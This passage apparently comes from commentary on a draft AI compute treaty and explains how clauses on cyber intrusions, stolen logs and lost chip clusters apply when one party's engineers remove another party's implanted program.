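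In subparagraph (iv), "neither authorises nor prohibits" prevents A from claiming that B, by signing, consented to break-ins. "Prevent" covers patching and "end" covers eviction. Both apply whatever the engineers knew and whenever they acted, so they can remove a program without first finding out who sent it or whether it was there for verification or sabotage. "Within that jurisdiction" keeps B from using the subparagraph to justify an attack on A's servers.

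The phrase "however that Party obtains them" in subparagraph (v) extends the ban to logs that A steals. The phrase "to mislead another Party about compliance" allows engineers to set up a sandbox to study a thief.

Subparagraph (vi) uses "loses" so that the parties don't have to argue about whether B disconnected the cluster on purpose. The draft defines a covered chip cluster as a group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, and sets the Strict Post-training Threshold at 10²³ operations. The 24-hour minimum therefore matters for clusters of more than about 1,170 H100s, and smaller clusters get more time. The final sentence lets B account for its chips without telling A which of its programs the engineers found.

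Under this text, B's engineers did not breach the treaty when they deleted A's program, changed the passwords and fixed the flaw, and they would not breach it by doing the same the night before an illegal run. A would have to detect the run itself, through inspectors, meters, an employee or a program the engineers had missed.
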